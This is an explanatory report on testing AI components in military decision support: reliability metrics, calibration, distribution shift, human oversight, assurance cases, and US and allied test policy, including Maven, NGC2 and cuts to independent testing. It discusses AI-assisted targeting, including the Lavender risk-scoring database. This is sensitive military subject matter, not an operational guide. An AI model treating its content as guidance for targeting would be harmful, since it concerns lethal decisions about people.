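# Evaluating AI components in military decision support for reliability, human oversight and operator fit

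## What military decision support systems are and what evaluation must show

A decision support system is software that gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Armed forces use such systems to find objects in drone and satellite images, summarise intelligence, rank possible targets and compare plans. A person then accepts, changes or rejects the result. That step separates decision support from an autonomous weapon, which can select and engage a target with no human input at the time.

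Decision support systems date from the 1970s. According to Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Saying "AI"*, early developers relied on intricate decision trees, which are branching chains of if-then questions, and improved them by writing more expert knowledge into the branches. Wood and colleagues explain the software's role with Colonel John Boyd's OODA loop, which models decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. While a commander observes and orients, the software sorts raw intelligence into a coherent picture. To help the commander decide, it can generate and rank proposed plans, called courses of action.

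Machine learning lets developers build these systems by training a model on large numbers of examples instead of writing rules. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the examples well enough. An AI component is a trained model inside a larger system. It might be an image detector or a large language model, which produces text in reply to text.

A tester can find mistakes in a decision tree by reading it. If one branch labels every tracked vehicle a tank, an engineer can see the error and correct that branch. An image detector's behaviour depends on many numerical settings that nobody wrote and nobody can read as rules, so the tester has to run it on many examples and count its errors. The result holds for examples of that kind but may not hold for others. A detector trained only on desert images, for instance, may do badly in snow. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference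 between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists such shifts among the main reasons for caution about AI in operational decisions.

Most large systems combine the two approaches. Palantir, an American software company, says that its MetaConstellation platform uses learned models to extract objects from images and meaning from text, while users write their own rules for when the software should alert them. A report that "the AI" in such a product is 90 per cent accurate omits which component was tested and on which task. Wood and colleagues illustrate this problem with two narrower tools. False matches and ethnic bias are the obvious concerns with Clearview AI's face recognition, whereas Primer's speech-analysis software is more likely to make errors on a local dialect.

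### The path of one recommendation

In an invented but ordinary case, a drone camera photographs a tree line, and the image reaches a headquarters with a time and a position attached. The first AI component, a vision model, searches the image and returns a box around a shape, a label ("rocket launcher") and a confidence score of 0.8. The score helps only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80 per cent of all boxes with a score of 0.8 should contain what the label says.

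The next step is fusion, in which software compares the box with other data, such as a radar track and a radio intercept from the same valley, and works out whether they concern one vehicle or several. Developers may build this step from fixed rules, statistics or another learned model. If the shape is really a lorry and the radio belongs to somebody else nearby, a wrong match turns two weak reports into one that looks confirmed.

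The system then adds the object to a ranked list, ordered for example by the threat to friendly troops. The ranking may follow a commander's written priorities or use scores from a learned model, and some systems also propose a weapon for each target. The operator sees the result on a screen as a map symbol or a table row, sometimes with a summary from a language model. A display does not need AI, but its designer decides how much of the original evidence the operator can see. Wood and colleagues warn that the way a recommendation appears can predispose people to accept it.

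An officer then decides whether to order a fire mission, send a second drone for a closer look, or do nothing. The officer can make two kinds of error in using the system. Automation bias is relying on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants, for example by following wrong advice. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Evaluators hope to find appropriate reliance, where the officer follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

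During exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, the US Army's 4th Infantry Division trained models to review sensor data and nominate targets (Heininger, 2025, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*). The commander reviewed the nominations and decided whether to order a fire mission.

### Describing and recommending

The components along this path do different jobs, so testers cannot score them all in the same way. Detectors and summarisers describe the present, and testers can usually compare their outputs with a ground truth, or known correct answer. In an exercise, for example, testers know where the vehicles are because they placed them. Summaries take more judgement to score because careful readers may disagree about what to include, but testers can check them against the source documents for invented facts.

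Predictions are harder to evaluate, though some are harder than others. CSET separates predictions that rest on physical laws from those that involve human interactions. A gunner can check a predicted impact point by firing the gun. No amount of data can remove the uncertainty about what an enemy will do tomorrow, and data about combat is scarce. If a model gives a 70 per cent chance that a column will take the northern road and the column goes south, that alone does not show that the forecast was wrong. Evaluators would need many comparable forecasts to check whether events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and wars seldom provide enough of them.

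Recommendations are harder to evaluate. A commander who follows a proposed plan learns how it turned out, but not how the rejected plans would have turned out. There may also be no single best plan, because the choice depends on how the commander weighs time, ammunition and the risk to civilians. Testers therefore use indirect measures of a recommendation's quality.

| Output | What a tester can compare it with | Main difficulty |
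|---|---|---|
| Box around a vehicle | The vehicle's known position and type | Test images may not resemble the theatre of war |
| Summary of reports | The reports themselves | Readers differ on what matters |
| Forecast of an enemy move | The move, once it happens | Few comparable cases |
| Ranked target list | Rankings by experienced officers | Experts disagree and may share an error |
| Course of action | Expert judgement or simulated outcomes | The simulation rests on assumptions of its own |

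Some outputs describe the present but are still hard to check. The best-known example is Lavender, a database that the Israel Defense Forces used. Wood and colleagues, relying on reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, describe how it combined phone records, social-media connections and changes of address into a risk score for each person, and how the highest scores marked people for possible lethal action. To test whether such a system correctly identifies militants, testers cannot place known militants in a city as they would place a lorry in a field to test vehicle detection, and the labels available for measuring accuracy are intelligence staff's own judgements. Wood and colleagues also observe that an intelligence tool and a target-nominating tool can make exactly the same mistake, but with different consequences.

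### Maven and Next Generation Command and Control

The Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and Palantir develops, is an example of how these parts work together. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes it as gathering intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps for commanders and analysts. Maven grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to apply machine learning to drone footage.

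Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes how Maven works, based on Palantir's public demonstrations. Vision models detect and classify objects in feeds from more than 150 sources. Yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component, the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender", proposes which weapons platform and munition to assign to each target. Maven therefore combines components that describe the scene and components that recommend actions in one interface. A vendor's demonstration can establish that these functions exist, but not how often their outputs are correct.

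Two claims about Maven's speed are relevant to human oversight. In March 2026 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that the system can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware also reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using roughly 20 people, reportedly matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell in the Iraq war. These are separate claims, but as an illustration, if 20 people did nothing but review 1,000 recommendations an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation.

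Maven spread quickly in 2026, the year of the US war with Iran. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record by the end of September, which would give it stable funding in the multi-year defence budget. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Tom's Hardware gave a figure of more than 20,000 active users in March; perhaps the Pentagon counts everyone with an account. Since 1 October a new licence has opened the system to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves. Terrill notes that some 5,500 Marines had used it in the month before an August training summit. By late November the Coast Guard was pursuing it as well (Harper 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven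 Smart System*).

The platform's uses are also expanding. In ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer names logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting data as new applications. Evidence that a detector works on drone video does not show that the same platform estimates ammunition stocks reliably. CSET cautions that flexible systems without well-defined uses can confuse operators and lead to misuse.

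Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a US Army programme to replace separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace management with shared data. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes four layers in *Army Modernization* (2026). The transport layer moves information by radio and satellite; the infrastructure layer supplies computing and storage; the data layer gives every application a common source of data and includes AI services; and users work in the application layer. Anduril, Palantir, Raft and Striveworks built the common data software with the Army, and in October 2026 the Army announced contracts with nine companies for applications to run on it, as reported in Military Times' *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026).

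The prototype phase ended in July 2026 with an exercise in the Californian desert. The commander of the 4th Infantry Division said in an Army release that "NGC2 is functional but not optimized" (DVIDS, *Army leaders*). Fielding since then has been partial. III Armored Corps is receiving only the transport and infrastructure layers, so it can count as an NGC2 unit before it has the data layer's AI services (DefenseScoop, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026). I Corps, which faces the Pacific, was to start receiving all four layers in October, beginning with software. Its commander wants the system across the corps by the end of fiscal 2027 but told reporters that the pace depends on resources (Ceder, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, 2026). The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032.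 GAO found no detailed schedule of which units would receive the system in which year.

### Reliability, oversight and fit

Evaluators of such systems must establish three separate qualities. Reliability is how consistently a component performs its task correctly under stated conditions of use. Human oversight means the arrangements by which people check, correct or stop what the system proposes or does. Operator fit is how well a system suits its operators' tasks, knowledge, time and workload. It is a central concern of human-systems integration, the engineering discipline that fits systems to the people who operate and maintain them.

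A tool can pass on reliability and still fail on operator fit and human oversight, as an invented case shows. A brigade receives a tool that searches drone images for rocket launchers. The contract requires it to find at least 90 of every 100 launchers and raise a false alarm on no more than 2 of every 100 empty images. In tests it finds 95 and raises 1, so it passes on reliability. The brigade's drones then collect 10,000 images in a day, 100 of which show a launcher. At the tested rates, the tool raises 95 correct alerts and 99 false ones, and a single officer handles all 194. To see the original image, she must open another program, which takes ten minutes per alert, or more than 32 hours in all. Because checking takes so long, she approves alerts on the score alone, so the tool's poor fit with her work also undermines human oversight.

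The developer then places the image beside each alert. A check now takes two minutes, the day's alerts take six and a half hours, and the officer likes the tool. But the image is too coarse to tell a launcher from a lorry, and she approves 80 of the 99 false alarms. The tool now passes on operator fit but still fails on human oversight, and the detector's measured reliability hasn't changed. An evaluator who checked only the contract's figures would have missed both the earlier problem with fit and the problem with oversight. Asking only whether the officer was satisfied would have missed the oversight problem, which is the worse of the two. For this reason, CSET asks about the capabilities and limits of the human-machine team as a single system.

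Military testing traditionally has two parts. Developmental testing looks for faults and measures performance against requirements while a system is being developed, and would produce the launcher tool's 95 per cent figure. Operational testing puts the system in front of typical users in realistic conditions to see whether it serves its mission, and should reveal that the officer is overloaded. The Pentagon has a separate office for independent operational evaluation, DOT&E, whose work appears in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). GAO has urged the Pentagon to involve testers in acquisition strategies, test iteratively and seek users' views throughout.

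NGC2 already works somewhat in this way, with soldiers trying prototypes while engineers change them. Army evaluators wrote detailed reports after several of these events. GAO reports that, after an event in January and February 2026, the evaluators found that AI and machine-learning applications had advanced, but this finding does not show how often a model errs. They also found the transport layer resilient, though the event had not stressed it to full capacity, and left simulated degraded communications as a focus for later tests.

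Evidence from all such tests can feed an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The argument can go out of date quickly when the system has learned components. Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's command-and-control acquisitions, told Heininger that the Army wants model developers and soldiers to be able to fine-tune models at the edge, meaning close to the fighting. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new data, so the unit's model may then behave differently from the one the testers measured.

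## Engineering standards and official test guidance

An engineering standard turns a concern about a system into something a tester can check. An engineer first rewrites the concern as a requirement, a statement that a measurement could show to be false. A tester then runs an agreed test and compares the result with a pass mark, and the programme keeps a record detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the test or dispute the outcome. The pass mark has to be set before the test, because a team that has already seen a score of 87 per cent can easily persuade itself that 85 is enough.

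### From a concern to a pass mark

No test can show whether a detector meets the requirement "The detector must be reliable", because the requirement doesn't specify a task, conditions or a number. The contract for the launcher tool in the earlier example was better because it required the tool to find at least 90 of every 100 launchers and raise at most 2 false alarms per 100 empty images. But it didn't specify the conditions, so a supplier could meet it with pictures of launchers parked on bare ground at noon.

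A fuller version might require the detector to mark at least 90 of every 100 launchers of the listed types when at least half of the vehicle is in view. This requirement would apply in daylight, with at least five kilometres' visibility and the drone flying between 300 and 1,500 metres up, over farmland, towns, snowfields and woodland.

To test this, the evaluator collects 100 launcher images from each terrain, excluding flights that supplied training data. Statistical test design determines how many images are needed to support a claim this strong. Suppose the detector finds 99 launchers on farmland, 98 in towns, 97 in snow and 72 in woodland. It passes with 366 out of 400, or 91.5 per cent. Yet it would miss more than a quarter of the launchers in images from a brigade fighting in woodland. The requirement should therefore apply the pass mark to each terrain separately.

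The limit on false alarms has to be set differently, because it depends on how many alerts the officer can check in a day. Of the brigade's 10,000 daily images, 100 show a launcher. A detector that just meets the contract raises 90 correct alerts and 198 false ones. If the officer has five hours for checking and each check takes two minutes, she can clear 150 alerts. That leaves room for 60 false alarms among the 9,900 empty images, or about 6 per 1,000. The contract's limit of 20 per 1,000 was testable but too high for her to check every alert.

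The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, illustrates the same problem with an imaginary chemical-agent detector. If the contractor's incentives reward only detecting attacks, training will penalise missed attacks heavily, and false alarms may rise until the device is useless on a mission. The guidebook therefore asks testers to find out what the developers aim to maximise, and to warn the programme manager if it differs from what commanders need.

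The record of the launcher test should identify the model version, the source of the images, the confidence score at which the tool raises an alert, and every launcher it missed. According to the guidebook, it is generally impossible to predict how much retraining will change a model's performance. The tester therefore has to repeat the test after each retraining.

### The Pentagon's guidebook

The guidebook's central premise is that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It gives five reasons: unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small input changes, opaque models, very large numbers of parameters, and complex dependence on training data.

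This problem is new because learned models behave less predictably than aircraft. Testers can fly an aircraft at a few altitudes and speeds and estimate its behaviour in between, because that behaviour mostly changes smoothly. They can use physics to predict where it won't, such as near the speed of sound. For most learned models, no theory predicts where performance will change abruptly. Poor performance may occur in patches throughout the ordinary range of use, so a detector could find launchers in fields and in barns but miss one beside a hay trailer. Test designs that estimate performance between tested points then make the model look more predictable than it is.

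The Department of Defense recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Conventional test designs may be enough to measure the average. To find the worst case, testers search for failures, using each result to choose the next test. Engineers often express hardware reliability as the average time between failures, but that measure is less suited to AI models because software does not wear out and a model's errors follow no such pattern in timing or size.

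The guidebook's first remedy is to involve testers before a formal acquisition programme exists, when they can still ask whether enough relevant data is available, whether the vehicle or headquarters can power and cool the computers, and whether people could do the job the plan gives them. Testers should also help write the contract. A supplier may regard its training data as intellectual property, and if the contract gives the government no access to that data, testing may take longer and cost more.

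Data checks have two parts. Verification means checking that the data are correct, properly labelled, sufficient in quantity and free from deliberate poisoning. Validation means checking that they suit the mission. A perfectly labelled set of desert photographs would pass verification but fail validation for a forest mission. The guidebook recommends a data card, a short document stating where the data came from, why they were collected, how developers altered them and what limitations they have. It also notes that statistical representativeness, which developers normally want in a data set, can be a problem for the many military systems that have to work on very rare events, because a representative sample would contain almost no such events.

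Formal methods use mathematics and logic to prove that a system has a stated property. A proof can cover every input within a defined range, whereas a test samples only some of them. For a small neural network, an analyst might prove that no input in the range produces a combination of outputs known to be hazardous. The guidebook cites a tool, Neurify, that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, which is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. Most formal methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. To verify an image detector, an analyst would also need a mathematical definition of what a launcher looks like, and developers train a model because they lack one. The Department of Defense calls the use of formal methods on machine learning largely a research area.

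Runtime assurance is meant to catch a model's failures during use. Developers pair the learned model with a less capable but more dependable alternative, and a decision module chooses between them for each input. The module might check whether an image resembles anything in the training data, or whether a tiny change to the image would flip the answer. For an unfamiliar image, the launcher tool could send the officer the picture without a label. Testers must then establish that the module recognises bad cases and switches in time, and that the alternative can handle the cases it takes over. When the alternative is a person, testers must also test for fatigue, inattention and slow responses.

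The guidebook warns against requirements that use comparisons such as "detects targets as well as humans", which could refer to an average analyst or the best one, and to typical or peak performance. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which include being traceable and governable, are also hard to test because nobody has settled on numerical measures for them.

Even when a requirement is good, a model can pass by luck because test cases cover so few of the inputs it may encounter. One remedy is metamorphic testing, which changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer. For example, mirroring an image of a launcher should not change the model's label. If it does, the tester has found a fault without needing to know the correct label for either image.

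The February 2025 edition leaves most of generative AI, including language models, to later editions and describes testing it as in its infancy. People use these models for tasks that nobody trained them to do, so testers have to find out which tasks a model can do reliably as well as how well it does them. The guidebook would give a team evaluating the launcher detector a usable method, but it would offer little to a team evaluating the language model that summarises the day's reports.

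### What binds and what advises

The guidebook refers readers to MIL-STD-882E, the US military standard for system safety, issued in 2012 and amended in 2023. Under this standard, engineers list hazards, rate each by severity and probability, reduce the risks and have a designated authority accept whatever risk remains. Because the probability of software failure is hard to estimate, the standard assesses software by combining severity with the software's degree of control. Software that can cause an accident before anyone can intervene needs the most rigorous analysis and testing, while software that only informs an operator's decision may need less.

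Under this rule, the launcher tool could qualify for lighter scrutiny because an officer decides whether to fire. That is sensible if she examines each alert. In the earlier example, however, she approved alerts on the score alone, so the software had far more influence over the outcome than its formal category suggests. A safety analysis that relies on human oversight therefore needs evidence that the oversight works.

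Britain's Ministry of Defence published the first part of Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. This part is a directive, so the ministry's own teams must comply with it. It covers AI from planning to disposal and assigns responsibility for it to named senior officers.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC provide a shared vocabulary. Their standard ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, extends an older model of software quality with properties that matter for AI, such as robustness, transparency, and how far an operator can intervene before harm occurs. Developers can use it to check for important properties they have overlooked, but it sets no thresholds.

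NATO's 2021 AI strategy sets out six principles of responsible use, including reliability and governability, and the allies kept all six when they revised the strategy in 2024. The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI in defence makes recommendations. The European Union's AI Act is legally binding, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

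| Document | Who has to follow it | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Contractors whose contracts require it | A method for rating hazards and accepting risk |
| DoD Instruction 5000.61 | Pentagon components | Checks on models and data, and approval for a specific use |
| DoD Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon components developing or using autonomous weapons | Design, testing and review rules |
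| 2025 guidebook | Nobody | Test methods |
| JSP 936, part 1 | UK defence teams, and suppliers through contracts | Duties and lines of responsibility |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Nobody, unless a contract or law adopts it | Definitions of quality |
| NATO principles | Allied governments, as a political commitment | Aims |
| European Defence Agency white paper | Nobody | Recommendations |

None of these documents specifies how many launchers a detector must find. Each programme has to set that number itself, and a programme that sets it badly can still comply with every binding document on the list.

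### Assurance cases and readiness levels

In an assurance case for the launcher tool, the main claim might be that the tool is acceptable for drawing an officer's attention to possible launchers in daylight, in four kinds of terrain. Four smaller claims support it: the detector meets its performance targets in each terrain, the test images resemble those the brigade will collect, the officer can check every alert in the time available, and the brigade will notice if performance declines. The developer supports each smaller claim with evidence, such as the woodland test results or a timed trial with officers.

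This layout helps a reviewer see what would defeat the argument. If the brigade moves to a jungle, the claim about resemblance fails, and so does the main claim, even though every test score stays the same. The Department of Defense calls the collected evidence an "assurance package", which can include tests, simulations, formal proofs and the quality of the developer's processes.

Assurance cases can also mislead, since the people who write them usually want approval. These writers may list several safeguards and assume that at least one will work. The guidebook describes two accidents involving Cruise self-driving cars, including one in which a car dragged a pedestrian. An analysis found weaknesses in oversight, design, maintenance and testing. An assurance case that listed those four as separate layers of protection would have looked strong despite the weaknesses in each.

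Technology readiness levels are a cruder measure, running from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the system has worked successfully in operation. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that the scale misses the most common AI failures. A model can reach level 7, a prototype demonstrated in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The scale also doesn't explicitly account for data quality, transparency or operators' trust.

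They propose an AI readiness framework with five criteria, and a system would have to meet a minimum standard on every one:

- Alignment: the system's behaviour agrees with commanders' goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement.
- Justified confidence: test evidence shows that it performs within acceptable risk.
- Governance: someone controls model versions, monitors performance and can stop the system.
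- Data readiness: the training and test data are adequate for the mission.
- Human readiness: operators have the training, procedures and understanding to use it. (Separate human readiness levels already exist for this purpose.)

Requiring a pass on all five means that an excellent detector cannot make up for untrained operators. The standards for passing remain loose. Browne and Bailey suggest that a system might pass on alignment if extensive testing reveals no violations of certain constraints, and they concede that deciding what is aligned enough is partly a value judgement. They also expect the evidence to be expensive to gather, perhaps requiring thousands of simulated sorties for one system. Their framework is a proposal that programme managers are not required to use.

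### Policy changes in 2025 and 2026

Three months after the guidebook appeared, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut DOT&E, the independent operational test office, to no more than 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In his 27 May memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that no law required and that slowed weapons delivery. He projected savings of more than $300 million a year.

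The table of the office's authorised civilian positions in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) totals 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), reporting on the same audit, gives an earlier figure of 126. The land warfare group fell from 19 positions to 5. The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, though some left the list because testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled them. The office oversaw 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition.

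Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, often outside their expertise. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to have undocumented shortfalls when they reached troops. Military Times notes that this is a risk, and that GAO confirmed no case of it happening.

The public can also see less of the office's work. By August 2026 the office had put its reports behind a login that requires a Pentagon-issued card (Military Times, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). An official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. Critics see the change as an attempt to avoid scrutiny while the department asks for record budgets. Both could be true, but removing whole reports also withholds the evidence outside researchers would need to judge a system.

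The AI strategy that Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026 went further. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told its chief AI office to arrange with vendors to make the latest models deployable within 30 days of public release. The department also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. The board answers to the under secretary whose office published the 2025 guidebook.

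The memo is slightly ambiguous about testing. Its list of "blockers to" eliminate includes those to test and evaluation, which could mean removing obstacles to tests. But the list ends with other policies that inhibit rapid fielding, and that wording implies that testing is itself an obstacle. Hegseth's remarks in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* do not settle this, though his promise to blow up such barriers suggests the second reading.

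What the board can waive depends on each requirement's legal status. It cannot waive the operational and live-fire tests that Congress requires by law for major weapons programmes. In principle, it could waive parts of the Pentagon's own instructions and directives. The guidebook needs no waiver because teams are not required to follow it.

### Speed against testing

Hegseth argues for speed on the grounds that if a rival adopts better models sooner, American troops will face that rival with older tools, and a lengthy test does nothing to protect them in the meantime. In November 2025 he summarised the policy as "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The January memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It proposes continuous field experiments instead, with operators giving feedback within days and developers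 updating the software in response. Field experiments have an advantage over laboratory tests because soldiers in the field encounter distribution shift that a prepared test set may lack.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, accept part of this. They think the non-statutory barriers should have been removed long ago, but object that the Pentagon did not build the staff, infrastructure and policy to evaluate what it then adopted. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight without a matching increase in evaluation capacity. A presidential memorandum in June, NSPM-11, made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office responsible for it and directed no money to it. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that haste can be self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust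 a model when nobody has established how it fails, and then they work around it. They report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

Operators can report only the faults they notice, so field feedback will leave out a launcher that the tool missed and the officer never saw. The Department of War also wants usage and mission impact to guide future funding. Heavy use may show that a tool fits the work, but it may equally reflect automation bias. Someone still has to compare the tool's outputs with ground truth.

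Thirty days can be enough for that. Once a team has a labelled test set, it can quickly test a new version of an image detector and check whether performance has declined. A trial with representative crews takes longer to organise. The 30-day target, the Pentagon's shortest deadline, applies to newly released commercial models. These are chiefly general-purpose language models, which its testers knew least about how to test and for which the 2025 guidebook offers the least help.

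The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law three weeks before the January strategy, requires a Pentagon team to assess AI models. The chief digital and AI officer leads the team, which must assess major AI systems by 2028 and closes by 2030, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes a department-wide framework that includes performance standards. According to Lawfare, the framework also includes testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive this duty because it is statutory.

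The office in charge may struggle to carry it out. Its responsible AI division had filled only three of ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to another GAO audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring, according to *GAO* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), a digest of press coverage of the audit. The digest also reports that GAO counted 29 unfinished efforts among the 64 in the department's responsible AI plan.

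The House defence bill for fiscal 2027 includes a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. The version that the House Armed Services Committee approved in June also contained a framework to speed up the deployment and security approval of AI models, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. Neither that bill nor the Senate committee's draft had become law by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two.

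## Laboratory tests of components that detect and classify

Laboratory testers usually run an image detector on images whose contents they already know and compare each output with this ground truth. Each comparison has four possible results: the detector finds a real target, misses one, raises a false alarm or correctly ignores something harmless. A confusion matrix is a table showing how often each result occurs.

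### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. It finds 90 per cent of the targets and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other objects.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Not a target | 495 (false positives) | 9,405 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

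Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds, here 90 of 100. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that set off an alert, here 495 of 9,900. Precision is the share of alerts that are right, here 90 of 585, or about 15 per cent. An officer who checks every alert will therefore look at more than five harmless objects for each real target found.

Precision is low here because targets are rare. If 5,000 of the 10,000 objects were targets, the same detector would raise 4,500 correct alerts and 250 false ones, and its precision would be 95 per cent. Test sets often contain a far higher share of targets than a battlefield does, because testers need many targets to measure recall. An evaluator therefore has to recalculate precision for the share of targets, or base rate, that the unit will meet.

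In satellite images the base rate can be tiny. Vice Admiral Whitworth, as director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), estimated in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* that an object his agency needs to identify fills about 0.02 per cent of the picture. If software cut such a picture into 5,000 tiles the size of the object, one tile would contain it, and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 250 false alerts.

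Accuracy, the share of all outputs that are right, does not reveal this problem. The detector in the table is 95 per cent accurate, but a detector that never raised an alert would be 99 per cent accurate. The Department of Defense makes the same point in its 2025 guidebook with a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack. Such a model would be useless even though it would be right 99.99999 per cent of the time.

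Developers can trade recall against false alarms by changing the threshold, the confidence score at which the detector raises an alert. With a lower threshold, the detector flags more targets but also more harmless objects. Testers plot the trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

Some reports combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean. The detector in the table has an F1 score of about 0.26. A detector with the two figures swapped would have the same score, but it would be right in 90 per cent of its alerts and miss about 85 of every 100 targets. An officer watching for launchers about to fire on her own troops might tolerate the first detector but not the second. The guidebook therefore has testers ask the people who will use a system how much each kind of error matters to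 them.

### Checking the confidence scores

To measure calibration, the match between a detector's stated confidence and how often it is right, testers sort the outputs into groups by confidence. In each group they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group. Here is an example with 100 alerts:

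| Stated confidence | Alerts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The expected calibration error is (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.09. The stated confidence therefore differs from actual accuracy by nine percentage points on average, but by 20 points in the last group.

A detector with a low calibration error is not necessarily useful. If 15 per cent of its alerts are correct and it scores every alert 0.15, its calibration error is zero, but the scores don't help the officer decide which alert to open first.

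Calibration also depends on the base rate. On a test set in which half the objects are targets, a well-calibrated score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the object is a target. If only 1 object in 100 is a target, the same evidence from the image gives odds of 4 to 99, or a chance of about 4 per cent. The officer's screen would still show 0.8, so she could not tell from the score that the chance was lower.

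In December 2021, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) picked up a well-known example of failed calibration from Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The Air Force had given an experimental target-recognition program data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then switched to one that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its stated confidence was 90 per cent. Because the angle and the number of missiles changed together, the result doesn't show which caused the failure. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed the training data.

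### Recognising an unfamiliar input

A low confidence score is the simplest warning that an image may be unfamiliar. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart, Jeschke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a display that gives submarine crews this warning. When the classifier's confidence in a ship's type is low, a notice over the periscope image shows that the software needs the user's help. In the paper's example, the scores for a fishing boat do not clearly favour "civilian" or "military". A heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that influenced the result, shows that the boat's harpoon raised the military score. The display is a design sketch, so it is not evidence that a crew would notice the warning under pressure.

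A warning of this kind would not have helped in the Air Force test, because the program's confidence stayed high. A more direct method measures how far a new image lies from the training images. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, with similar lists for images it processes in similar ways. The developer stores the lists for the training images and measures how far each new image's list is from the nearest stored ones. To set a limit, the developer tests images of familiar kinds that were not used in training and finds the distance within which, say, 95 per cent of them fall. Any image beyond that distance triggers a warning, including 5 per cent of ordinary images, which would be 500 a day for the brigade in the earlier example.

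Developers can also train several models separately and flag the images on which they disagree. Both methods can fail, because a network may have learned to ignore the feature that has changed, and models that share training data may make the same mistake.

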